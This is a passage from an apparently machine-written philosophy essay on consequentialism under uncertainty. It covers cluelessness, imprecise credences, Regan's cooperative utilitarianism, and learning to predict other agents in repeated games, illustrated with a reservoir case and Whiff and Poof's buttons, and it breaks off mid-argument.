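Still, a choice can be open and have a definite chance of going one way. Prior compared free choices to electrons' jumps between orbits, and quantum mechanics gives such jumps precise chances even if nothing causes them. If there is a 0.7 chance that the town will share, the town can still refuse. Adams also accepted that an attack by Saul was probable, given Saul's plans and temperament. But it is doubtful whether plans and temperaments fix a chance as exact as 0.7.

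The planners may not need numerical probabilities. Hájek says that he needs only comparisons between chances, and in the reservoir case a comparison is sometimes enough. If the town is more likely to share than to refuse after the city builds, Build scores more than 6, while Wait can't score more than 6 under any probabilities. But if sharing is equally likely after either action and less likely than refusing, the planners need at least a rough number for its chance. Build scores higher, by 5.2 to 4.8, if the chance is 0.4, and Wait scores higher, by 4.2 to 2.8, if it is 0.1.

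### An average that never happens

Build's expected value of 6 is an average, and no possible history has that value. Consequentialists believe that what matters is what happens, so they have to explain why an agent should maximise such an average.

A common explanation appeals to the long run. If a hundred cities face separate decisions like this one, each with even odds, building will produce about 600 in total and waiting about 500. This holds only if the hundred responses are independent. If they all depend on the same town's vote, building produces either 1,000 or 200, just as a single city gets either 10 or 2. The explanation also doesn't help with total consequences, because the history of the world happens only once.

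Jill's case provides a better explanation. She can't aim at the best actual outcome, because she can't choose to "give John whichever drug will cure him". One could say that she *ought* to give the cure but ought to *try* only for the best expected result. If the outcome depends on an open choice, even this compromise fails, because there may be no best actual outcome.

According to Hájek's version, if the city builds on good odds and the town refuses, building was objectively right, although the result was only 2. Moore would call it wrong. Hájek's version removes Boulter's difficulty about timing, because the chances that make building right exist when the city builds. But Boulter had already objected that expected consequences aren't consequences. A consequentialist who accepts this version has to give up the claim that an action's actual results make it right, and say instead that its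 rightness depends on the values and probabilities of its possible results.

### Cluelessness about the distant future

James Lenman raised another challenge in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). As Joanna Burch-Brown summarises it in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Lenman argues that consequentialism can't guide us because we can never know most of the consequences of our actions. One reason we can't know them is that a small delay can change who is born, as in Hájek's trip to the pub.

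In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves thinks that the *actual* values of these remote effects almost certainly don't cancel out. Imagine each effect as a step of one unit forwards or backwards, with even odds. Your expected distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps take you about twice as far on average. The combined effect of countless unforeseen events will therefore almost certainly be larger than the good you do by helping one old lady across the road. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that either of two actions will have the better actual consequences.

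The effects on *expected* value can still cancel exactly. Helping the old lady might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, whom not helping her would prevent. For every such story, there is an equally plausible one with the actions swapped. These stories have the same structure as the patterns Share only after Build and Share only after Wait. If the two stories are equally probable, the dictator is equally likely after either action, so the comparison depends only on the foreseeable benefit to the old lady.

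Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, according to which we should give equal credence to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. A well-known defect of the principle is that the probabilities it gives depend on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you divide them into ten colours.

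Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. We can't do without some principle of this kind. If you know nothing about a coin except that someone is about to toss it, any credence in heads other than one half seems arbitrary. Researchers who interpret medical trials often start by spreading their credence evenly, so a person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Elinor Mason argues similarly in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that practical rationality would collapse without the principle, although it has no independent defence. Greaves admits that nobody yet knows exactly how to restrict the principle.

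An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, gives a simpler reply to Lenman. If we have no idea what the remote consequences will be, they give us no reason for or against any action, so the visible reasons decide the matter. But this reply assumes that complete ignorance should count for nothing on either side, so it also needs something like the principle of indifference.

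Hájek is sceptical of Greaves's appeal to indifference, even in cases like that of the old lady. He relies instead on the stability of chances. Arriving at the pub a millisecond later might change who is born, but it hardly changes the chance that the future will contain tyrants. He compares the effects of an action to balls falling through a Galton board, a vertical board studded with pegs. Nobody can predict where a particular ball will land, but the balls pile up in a bell shape under the release point, and moving that point left moves the whole pile left. In the same way, he thinks, we can be almost certain that a killing spree shifts the distribution of possible futures towards worse ones, compared with giving to Oxfam.

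This also answers Fred Feldman's 2006 objection that turning to expected utility does not make utilitarianism any more practical. As Greaves describes it, Feldman's argument assumes that we must estimate each action's expected value before we can compare the actions. We need only the difference between those values. Hájek points out that we know a drive across a city will probably be shorter after rush hour, even if we have no idea how long it would take at either time.

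### When the effects are other people's responses

Greaves thinks that a different kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, is much harder. It has these features:

1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better.
2. We have other reasons to think that those of the alternative would tend to be substantially better.
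3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Evaluators can estimate how many children the nets save from malaria. But saving children also affects the size of the population, both because the survivors may have children of their own and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to give the two conclusions equal credence.

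Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that if outsiders pay for clinics, governments may provide less healthcare and citizens may demand less of it. The troublesome effects here are other people's choices. We have no reason to expect that a government would cut its health budget just as readily without the donations, because the donations are what would lead it to make the cut.

The reservoir raises the same difficulty. The wind disturbed by the planners' hands as they sign the contract might cause a storm or prevent one, and we can treat these possibilities as equally likely. But the town will react to what the city does. Building might encourage the town to share by showing that the city is committed, or it might make the town feel that the city no longer needs its help. The planners therefore have no general reason to give Share only after Build and Share only after Wait the same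 probability. The Galton board is also less reassuring here because its pegs stay in place wherever someone releases the balls, whereas people change their behaviour in response to what others do.

*Cluelessness* may draw the line between simple and complex cases too sharply. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Even in the simple case, the old lady might become more willing to trust strangers after being helped, or less willing to go out alone. Given such effects, it is not obvious that every story about helping her has an exact counterpart about leaving her to cross alone.

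### Imprecise credences

Traditionally, a credence is a single number such as 0.4. But as Carr (2020) notes, many philosophers have argued that rational people can have imprecise credences instead. Greaves represents these by a set of probability functions that the evidence supports equally well. The expected value of an action then varies from one function to another.

Suppose the planners' probability for Share after Wait is 0.5, but they can say only that the probability after Build is between 0.2 and 0.6. Wait scores 5, and Build scores anything from 3.6 to 6.8. Build is better if its probability is above 0.375 and worse if it is below, so the planners have no single ranking of the two options.

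If we add 1 to the value of every history in which the city builds, Build scores between 4.6 and 7.8, and the functions still give different rankings of the actions. So the actions aren't simply tied, because a small bonus for building would have broken a tie.

Overlapping ranges don't always prevent a ranking, however. Suppose instead that sharing has the same probability after either action, but that this probability could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. Build then scores between 5.2 and 8.4, and Wait scores between 4.8 and 5.6. Build scores higher whenever the shared probability is above one third, so it is better according to every function in the set. The planners should therefore compare the actions one probability function at a time, much as Horty compared them one state at a time.

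When the functions disagree, Greaves considers three rules:

- On the liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function. The city may either build or wait.
- On the restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any function. The city may neither build nor wait, so whatever it does is wrong.
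- On the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether an action is permissible if some functions rank it highest and others don't. It is indeterminate whether the city may build, and indeterminate whether it may wait.

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. The liberal rule makes them look like the choice facing Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good bales of hay, and most of us would just pick one. But explaining the discomfort doesn't settle what the planners should do, and Greaves isn't sure how seriously to take the discomfort, since most people choose degree courses or decide whether to give up caffeine on similarly inconclusive arguments without feeling paralysed. She allows that a rational agent might settle on precise credences and maximise expected value.

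Hájek thinks "cluelessness" is the wrong word for this predicament. If you know your own credences and values, you can calculate the expected values whenever they exist. When your credences are too imprecise to rank two actions, there is no hidden answer to discover. He thinks it is often indeterminate what you should do, given your own credences and values, and he doesn't regard this as a disaster.

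A similar choice between precise and imprecise probabilities has come up in the theory of artificial agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards. Some of the hypotheses AIXI considers predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than 1. Researchers sometimes interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. The paper argues that it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next, and to calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, a method for imprecise probabilities.

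In the reservoir example, suppose a hypothesis assigns probability 0.6 to Share after Build and 0.3 to Refuse, and leaves the remaining 0.1 unassigned. If the missing probability is a chance that history ends, with a value of 0, Build scores 6.6. If it represents ignorance, a cautious agent can assign it to the worse of the two responses, which gives Build 6.8. The usual way of calculating value in AIXI is a special case of the Choquet method, but Wyeth and Hutter find that the method doesn't cover every way of assigning utilities to histories that end in death. A cautious calculation of this kind always produces a number, so it can rank Build and Wait, but it does so by assuming the worst outcome wherever the probabilities are unknown.

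### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose that we instead set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide by the rest. They develop two versions, using imprecise probabilities. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) explains the difference. In bottom-up bracketing, we leave out each person for whom it is indeterminate which action is better, and add up the effects on everyone else. In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one action is determinately better.

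Suppose the reservoir would certainly benefit the city's residents by 3, but might help or harm farmers downstream by up to 10, depending on how the town responds. Ordinary expected value with imprecise credences gives no ranking. If we bracket the farmers, the city should build. This matches the common-sense view that the bednets' clear benefit to children should still count even though we can't tell what will happen to the population. But bracketing gives the farmers no weight, even though the planners have no reason to think that building and not building are equally good for the farmers.

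Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can also disagree. Suppose building would raise the value of one of two farms by 10, the planners have no idea which, and each farmer would pay 1 in tax. Either farmer might gain 9 or lose 1, so bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside. Top-down bracketing can take the two farmers together, so it counts the combined gain of 8, which is certain.

Considering people together causes a different problem. Suppose a reservoir might raise or lower one farmer's water supply by up to 5, and would change Dan's and Eve's supplies by the same amount each in the opposite direction. Building it would also give Dan a job worth 6 and flood a field of Eve's worth 6. The first farmer and Dan together are certain to gain 6, while the first farmer and Eve together are certain to lose 6. The total for all three could be positive or negative. The largest groups with a definite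 result therefore favour opposite actions. Bottom-up bracketing doesn't settle the matter either, because it sets aside only the first farmer, and the combined effect on Dan and Eve could still be positive or negative.

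## What happens when every agent aims at the best outcome?

So far only the city has aimed at the best result, and the planners have treated the town's choice as something to predict. But the town may have the same aim, and it may be trying to predict the city's choice. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern explained why this changes the problem. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, faces an ordinary maximisation problem because he controls some of the things that affect how well he does and can attach probabilities to the rest, such as the weather. A participant in a social economy also controls only some of these things, but other people control many of the rest, and they choose partly based on what they expect him to do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that he faces a mixture of conflicting maximisation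 problems, which is not itself a maximisation problem.

When everyone wants the same thing, the difficulty can disappear, depending on the numbers. It does in the reservoir case. Suppose the two councils vote on the same evening and the town also wants the best total result. Sharing is better than refusing whether the city builds or waits, so the town should share. The city can work this out, so it should build, and they get 10.

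### The two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, describes two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. Neither can influence what the other does. He credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with an essentially identical example from 1965. The values of the results are:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

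If Whiff and Poof both push, each has done the best he could, because either would have reduced the total from 10 to 0 by not pushing. The same is true if neither pushes, because either would have reduced the total from 6 to 0 by pushing. So when neither pushes, both have followed Moore's rule perfectly, but the total is 4 lower than it could have been.

This problem differs from Prior's because it remains even if there is a fact about what each of them will do and both know it. Each of Whiff's actions then has a definite value, so he can judge which is better by his objective. But if both agents follow that objective, they may still not produce the best result they can produce together.

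Whiff and Poof aren't selfish either. *Doing Our "Best"?* (Hayward 2023) describes someone who wants the world to become better and doesn't care whether he is the one who improves it. Whiff and Poof could both be like this and still end up with 6.

When two agents together produce the best result they can, each is also doing the best he can given what the other does. If Whiff could improve the result by changing only his own action, it wouldn't have been the best result for the pair. But each agent can do the best he can given what the other does without the pair producing its best result, and this is the only thing that goes wrong in the example.

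Regan thinks the same thing happens in many ordinary cases, such as paying taxes, voting and saving resources during a shortage. In one of his examples, a hundred people could take part in a project that is worth 110 if at least sixty of them join, no matter how many more do. Anyone who stays out produces 1 elsewhere. If exactly sixty join, the total is 110 + 40 = 150, and nobody could raise it by changing only their own choice. If nobody joins, the total is only 100, but nobody could raise that alone either.

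Peter Singer and others have suggested crediting each participant with a share of the whole benefit, instead of with the difference he makes. Regan shows that this leads to bad choices. Suppose ninety-nine people have already joined a project worth 110, and it doesn't need Jones. If he joins, his share is 110 ÷ 100, or 1.1, which is more than the 1 he could produce elsewhere, so on this view he should join. Now suppose the project is worth only 50, fifty-nine people have joined, and Jones's joining would produce the entire 50. His share would be 50 ÷ 60, which is less than 1, so on this view he should stay out.

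### Why pushing isn't simply the obvious answer

Most people feel that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational and well-meaning agents who understood such a case, and trusted each other to understand it, would act as if they had agreed on the best combination. Regan accepts that what they should do is in some sense obvious, but denies that the utilitarian principle makes it so. Under that principle, Whiff should push only if Poof does.

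Regan shows that appealing to symmetry does not always lead agents to the best outcome. The symmetry argument is that Whiff and Poof are in exactly the same position, so whatever is right for one must be right for the other, and if they have to do the same thing, they should both push. But suppose instead that both pushing produces 3, one pushing produces 4, and neither pushing produces 0. If they do the same thing, they get at most 3. To get 4, exactly one of them must push, even though their positions are identical. If each pushes with the same probability p, the expected total is 3p² + 8p(1 − p), which is never more than 3.2.

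In a subtler argument, Whiff reasons, "Poof always does the right thing. If I push, pushing is right for him, so he will push. If I don't push, not pushing is right for him, so he won't. I am therefore choosing between 10 and 6, and I should push."

The mistake is to infer that, because Poof did the right thing when neither pushed, he would have pushed if Whiff had. Since Whiff can't influence him, the natural assumption is that he wouldn't have. Whiff needs Poof to push only if Whiff pushes, but in the example Poof either pushes or doesn't, whatever Whiff does. Regan adds that if both agents were guaranteed to do the right thing whatever the other did, each choice would seem to determine the other, which is paradoxical.

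An agreement would help less than one might expect. Suppose Whiff and Poof promise each other to push. Whether both keep the promise or both break it, each does the best he can given what the other does. Singer and Mackie reply that an agreement gives each of them at least a slight reason to expect the other to push, and that this reason grows as each takes account of the other's expectations. Regan answers that this might work if they had no more reason beforehand to expect one result than the other. But if they had failed to push on an earlier occasion, they would also have some reason to expect the same again, and that reason would grow in the same way.

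### Where the probability comes from

Whiff could compare expected values instead. Let q be his credence that Poof will push. Pushing has an expected value of 10q and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − q), so pushing is better if q is greater than 3/8.

If Whiff has no idea what Poof will do, he might set q at one half. Pushing then scores 5 and not pushing scores 3. Poof can reason in the same way, so they both push and get 10. But Regan shows that this success is an accident of the numbers. Suppose the total is 5, instead of 0, if Whiff pushes alone, and everything else stays the same:

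- Whiff scores (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5 for pushing and (0 + 6) ÷ 2 = 3 for not pushing, so he pushes.
- Poof scores (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5 for pushing and (5 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5.5 for not pushing, so he doesn't.

They get 5, less than the 6 they would have got if neither had pushed. If Whiff follows Poof's reasoning, he will see that Poof isn't going to push, so his own credence of one half was wrong. He will then decide not to push either, since 6 is better than 5. So if Whiff thinks harder about what Poof will do, they get 6 instead of 10.

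In the original case, Poof will push if his credence that Whiff will push is greater than 3/8. Whiff's q should therefore depend on what he thinks Poof expects. But what Poof expects depends on what Poof thinks Whiff expects, and so on. Whiff can't find q first and then decide, because q depends on what Poof thinks Whiff will decide.

The mathematician John Nash supplied the standard way to resolve this circularity. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. If both agents expect both to push, each has a good reason to push, and their expectations come true. Neither has to explain where the expectation came from, because it is consistent with everything each believes about the other.

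But the same is true if both expect neither to push. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each pushes with probability 3/8. Both actions are then worth 3.75, so neither agent has a reason to change. The three equilibria are worth 10, 6 and 3.75, and requiring expectations to be consistent doesn't favour any of them.

Having several equilibria does less harm in a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss. All the equilibria of such a game have the same value, and neither player does worse if they follow different ones. But Whiff and Poof may get 0 if they follow different equilibria, so agents with identical aims can have less guidance than opponents.

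### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

On a subjective view of probability, Whiff may use any value of q that fits with his other credences. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored how adopting this view would affect game theory. Whiff's problem becomes an ordinary decision under uncertainty. He needs a credence about what Poof will do, but not a theory of how the game must end.

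Kadane and Larkey found that some of game theory's usual distinctions then seem unimportant, such as whether there are two players or more, and whether one player's gain is always another's loss. This makes sense, because Whiff does the same calculation in each case once he has his probabilities. The difference between playing once and playing repeatedly seems more important, presumably because earlier rounds give him evidence. They also thought that the search for "solution concepts", such as equilibrium, often obscures the difference between how people should play and how they do play.

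The economist John Harsanyi (1982) disagreed in a comment also titled *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He objected that rejecting these solution concepts throws away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. On this view, Whiff's credence should follow from what a rational Poof would do, rather than being whatever Whiff happens to believe.

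The reservoir case shows how this information can matter. If the councils vote at the same time, a planner whose credence in sharing was only 0.2 would score Build at 3.6 and Wait at 4.4, so she would wait. But if she knew that the town was rational and wanted the best total, she could work out that it would share, since sharing gives a better total whatever the city does. She could not then justify a credence of 0.2, even if it was consistent with the laws of probability.

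Someone who takes the subjective view can reply that a sensible planner would use this information anyway. But the two buttons suggest that rationality *by itself* doesn't always fix the credence. A rational Poof will push if he thinks it likely enough that Whiff will, and otherwise he won't. Whiff can be certain that Poof is rational, and that Poof is certain of the same about him, and still have no reason to prefer one value of q to another. To derive q, Harsanyi would need a further principle, such as that rational players expect the equilibrium that is best for everyone. This principle is plausible, but it goes beyond the idea that each player makes the best choice given his beliefs.

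Harsanyi also made the more modest claim that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be perfectly rational, which seems right. *Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a later note on the exchange, describes it as a dispute about the relative usefulness of game theory and decision theory. Whiff can use decision theory to work out what to do once he has a value for q, and game theory to work out which pairs of expectations are consistent, but he still has to decide what to expect.

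Using chances instead of credences doesn't help much. Suppose that, in the version where Whiff's pushing alone produces 5, each agent has a real chance of one half of pushing. On an objective theory based on chances, Poof should not push, even if Whiff is in fact about to push and Poof could have made the total 10. Regan finds it peculiar to treat Whiff as a random device when advising Poof, but as someone with a choice when advising Whiff. If we treated them both as random devices, neither would have a choice for the theory to guide. One could instead deny that agents should respond to the chances of other people's choices, but this would also rule out Hájek's version of consequentialism when the town's vote is open.

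### What a better theory would have to do

Regan asks what a theory would have to require so that the people who succeed in following it do as well as they can together. He doesn't try to say what q should be. As Sobel (2010) explains in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, Regan considers only "fully objective" theories, in which an agent's obligations don't depend on his possibly mistaken beliefs.

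He calls a theory adaptable if its followers, however many there are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Moore's rule isn't adaptable, because Whiff and Poof can both follow it and get 6 when they could have got 10. Another rule is to do your part in whatever pattern would be best if everyone followed it. This rule guarantees 10 if both agents follow it, but it requires Whiff to push even when Poof isn't going to, which produces 0.

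Regan proves that no theory can be adaptable if it judges people only by which actions they perform. The proof uses the original two buttons:

1. Suppose that such a theory is adaptable and that Poof isn't going to push. If Whiff follows the theory, he must produce the best result available to him, which is 6. So the theory must tell him not to push, whatever Poof's reasons are.
2. By the same argument, the theory must tell Poof not to push whenever Whiff isn't going to.
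3. So if neither of them pushes, both have followed the theory.
4. But together they could have produced 10. So the theory isn't adaptable after all.

This result applies to far more than Moore's rule. For example, Horty's orthodox definition of a right action also permits both agents not to push when neither pushes. To avoid the result, a theory has to consider how agents decide as well as what they do.

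### Cooperative utilitarianism

According to Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, each agent should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, so as to produce the best results possible given how everyone else behaves. An agent follows it in five steps:

1. Be ready to do your part in a joint attempt to produce the best results.
2. Work out which other people are also ready, understand the situation, and can correctly identify the others who are ready.
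3. Find out what everyone else is doing, or how they would respond to what the cooperators might do.
4. Identify the best plan for the cooperators, given the behaviour of the others.
5. Do your part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps successfully, each recognises the other as a cooperator. The best plan for the two of them is to push, so they get 10. If Poof is selfish and isn't going to push, Whiff is the only cooperator. The best plan for a group of one is the same as following Moore's rule, so Whiff doesn't push and gets 6. The theory therefore doesn't require anyone to make a useless sacrifice just because other people ought to have joined in.

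The same is true in larger groups. In the project that needs sixty people, suppose there are fifty cooperators and twenty of the other people will join anyway. Forty of the cooperators should join, and the other ten should stay out and produce 1 each. If there are only thirty cooperators, they can't bring the number up to sixty, so they should all stay out.

The first version of the project is more complicated because any forty of the fifty cooperators would be enough. Regan deals with such cases by having cooperators choose a tentative plan and check that the others have chosen the same one. This is hard to do, especially if they can't communicate.

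Regan argues that Whiff can avoid the earlier circle because he doesn't need an independent prediction of what Poof will do. He needs to know that Poof has reached the right conclusions so far and will act on his final conclusion. Their shared plan then tells them both to push, and neither has to settle on a value for q. Each still has to know what the other thinks of him, and Regan agrees that cooperation can fail because of such beliefs. If Poof is willing to cooperate but wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish, he may decide not to push, and the best Whiff can then do is not to push either. Regan acknowledges that the theory doesn't fully explain when a group of cooperators will stop checking one another's conclusions, but he proves that a group that follows it successfully will end up with the best plan.

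The theory guarantees good results only to people who follow it successfully, which requires identifying their partners correctly, and this is often the hardest part. If Whiff mistakes a selfish Poof for a cooperator, he will push alone and produce 0. He will have tried to follow the theory and failed because one of his beliefs was false. In practice, Regan recommends a simpler procedure: be willing to cooperate, judge as well as you can how many others are willing, and do your part in what seems the best plan for that group.

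### What the theory costs

Cooperative utilitarianism requires people to decide in the right way, so it isn't a consequence-based objective in the strict sense. Two people can perform the same action with the same results while only one of them follows the theory. A consequentialist may reasonably wonder why the way people decide should matter apart from its effects.

The way agents decide can also have effects of its own. Regan imagines a mad telepath who will blow up Macy's department store if he detects Whiff using the cooperative procedure. Whiff would then do far more good by tossing a coin. The definition of an adaptable theory counts only the results of the actions people choose, so even an adaptable theory can sometimes lead to worse results overall. Regan argues that no theory can avoid every problem of this kind. A theory that judges only actions fails in the two-button case, and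 a theory that also requires a way of thinking could provoke a telepath who dislikes it. He considers the second problem much rarer, and in most cases the effort of thinking about cooperation is surely small compared with what people gain from it.

Another objection is harder to dismiss as science fiction. Suppose Whiff acts before Poof, and Poof becomes unwilling to cooperate if Whiff believes he will, but willing if Whiff believes he won't. Whiff can't have a correct belief about whether Poof will cooperate, so he can't follow the theory. Regan regards such cases as rare and isn't certain how to handle them. He considers excluding people like Poof from the class of cooperators, or requiring agents to follow the theory only if they can. The second change would leave Whiff without advice when he most needs it.

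Open choices are also a problem for the theory because it requires Whiff to form correct beliefs about whether Poof will do his part and, if Poof isn't a cooperator, about how he will behave. If Poof hasn't decided and nothing settles what he will do, Prior would say there is no truth yet for Whiff's belief to match. Whiff can still rely on what he knows of Poof's character. If this makes him 90 per cent confident that Poof will push, pushing has an expected value of 9 and not pushing 0.6. But he is then acting on a credence about an open choice, and whether the two have cooperated depends on what Poof goes on to decide.

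## Can an agent learn to predict others who are learning about it?

Whiff and Poof push their buttons only once, so neither can learn from experience what the other tends to do. If they faced the same choice every day, each could record what the other did and adjust q, his credence that the other will push, to fit the record. This method works for predicting the weather, which doesn't react to forecasts. But Poof is also learning about Whiff, so if Whiff acts on his forecast, Poof may behave differently the next day.

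### One agent's score depends on everyone's policy

Reinforcement learning is a way of training AI systems by reward. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, set out how it works when there are several agents. At each step every agent acts, and the environment gives each of them an observation and a numerical reward. An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible record of what the agent has done and observed so far. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the value of agent i's policy is the total reward it can expect, with weights that let later rewards count for less:

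V_i(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …]

Here π₁ to πₙ are the policies of all n agents, r₁ is agent i's reward at the first step, γ₁ is the weight on that step, and E stands for expected value. All the policies appear on the left because any agent's actions can affect agent i's rewards. Agent i controls only its own policy, so it can't work out which policy is best without some view about the others' policies.

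Suppose the city replaces its reservoir with a temporary dam, which it can put up or leave in storage each year, with the same values as before. If the city builds with probability b, and the town shares with probability s after Build and w after Wait, the city's expected value for the year is b(2 + 8s) + (1 − b)(4 + 2w). Over the past twenty years, the town shared in four of the five years when the city built and nine of the fifteen when it waited. An AI planner that treats these frequencies as probabilities (s = 0.8 and w = 0.6) scores Build at 8.4 and Wait at 5.2, so it recommends building every year.

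But perhaps the town shared so readily because the city seldom asked for water. If the town shares only one year in ten once the city builds every year, Build is worth 2.8, and the city would have done better to wait. The planner's records were accurate, but they showed how the town treats a city that seldom builds, so another twenty years of the same kind of records would not have exposed the mistake.

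In Leike and colleagues' framework, the town may have had the same policy all along, even though we would naturally say it changed. A policy can depend on the whole record, so "share if the city has seldom built" is a single policy. Similarly, a learning agent has one policy, which includes its method of learning. The environment combined with everyone else's policies is what they call agent i's subjective environment. This is like a response pattern for every possible record, with probabilities instead of certain responses. The planner needs to know all of it, but its data cover only the kinds of record that the old policies produced. The framework also cannot directly represent the town that paid for a connecting pipe, because that town responded to a forecast of the city's decision, not to anything the city had done.

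### A small probability on the truth

The best-known optimistic result is due to Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. They make these assumptions:

- The players repeat the same game for ever, and each sees what the others do.
- Each player knows its own payoffs, though not necessarily the others'.
- Each starts with credences about the others' strategies and updates them by Bayes's rule, which raises the probability of a hypothesis when it predicts events better than its rivals.
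- Each chooses a strategy that is best given its credences.
- Each player's credences are compatible with the strategies that the others really use. It is enough to give those strategies some positive probability, however small.

The small probability in the last assumption is called the "grain of truth". Under these conditions, the players' predictions eventually become accurate, and their behaviour comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

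A grain of truth is enough because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose your opponent always plays heads. You give this hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand, and give the rest to the hypothesis that she is tossing a fair coin. Each time she plays heads, the odds in favour of "always heads" double. After ten rounds its probability is just over one half, and after twenty it is 99.9 per cent. If you had started with a probability of zero, no number of heads would have raised it.

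The theorem guarantees less than a consequentialist might want. Players may still have false beliefs about what would happen if they did something they never do. A city that waits every year could predict the town perfectly yet be wrong about how it would respond to a dam. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium players reach, so Whiff and Poof could learn to predict each other perfectly and settle on 6 a day instead of 10.

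### Matching pennies

The assumption about credences is harder to satisfy than it looks. In matching pennies, two players simultaneously show a coin each, heads or tails. The matcher wins a penny if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, because either could exploit any bias in the other's choices.

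Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) showed that in many repeated games, players with suitably open-minded beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not use. A 1996 version of the paper works through a simple case. Each player gives some probability to three strategies the other might use: always playing heads, always playing tails, and tossing a coin every time. If the opponent uses one of these, the player will learn to predict it.

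But none of the three is a good way to use what a player learns. If the matcher sees heads in the opening round, he can rule out "always tails", so his best choice is to play heads from then on. By the same reasoning, the mismatcher's best choice is to keep playing the opposite of what she saw. Suppose both begin with heads. From the next round on, he plays heads, she plays tails, and he loses every time. He has now seen her play both heads and tails, so he can only conclude that she is tossing a coin. Heads and tails are equally good against a coin, so he has no reason to change, and he can go on losing for ever while believing that he is having bad luck.

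Both players were perfectly rational given their beliefs. The problem was that each responded to the other's opening move, and neither had assigned any probability to a strategy that responds this way.

Adding more strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar studies "neutral" sets of strategies. Roughly, a neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats the players and their actions alike, and includes trivial variants of any strategy it contains. If it contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains one that picks among the same actions without randomising. The strategies that someone could write as a finite computer program form a neutral set. Nachbar proves that in matching pennies, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every pair of strategies in a neutral set while each also has a best strategy within the set. The same is true of many other games, in some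 cases only if the players are impatient enough.

In outline, the proof begins with the fact that for any strategy of the matcher's that doesn't randomise, another strategy mismatches it in every round. If the matcher's strategy is the best available given his beliefs, he must be convinced that he won't meet the one that beats it, because against that one he would do better by tossing a coin. But a neutral set that includes his strategy also includes one that beats it, which contradicts the assumption that he can learn to predict everything in the set.

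A list of every possible strategy would include each player's best one, but nobody can learn to predict every strategy on it. For any method of forecasting an opponent's next move, there is an opponent who always makes the move to which the method gives a lower probability.

Nachbar argues that cautious, open-minded beliefs aren't enough to guarantee that learning succeeds, so the players' expectations must be partly in equilibrium before they start. He doesn't claim that failure is certain or even likely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result to a wider class of games and beliefs.

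Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players only need to be able to predict what an opponent would do if playing optimally, not everything the opponent might do. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. Whiff and Poof, who want the same result, therefore have better prospects of learning an equilibrium than two players of matching pennies.

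### When players don't know each other's tastes

Nachbar's argument concerns what players believe at the start. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion without restricting those beliefs at all. In their example, two people called A and B play matching pennies every day, but the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize. For players who care only about the current day, the argument goes as follows:

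1. Suppose A expects B to play tails. A then has a best choice and makes it for certain.
2. If B is a good predictor, B foresees this and makes the best reply for certain.
3. In matching pennies, no pair of definite choices suits both players. So if both choose definitely, at least one has made a bad prediction.
4. For both to predict well, at least one of them must therefore be choosing at random.
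5. A rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to them. For example, if B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, the values B puts on the four prizes have to balance exactly at that figure.
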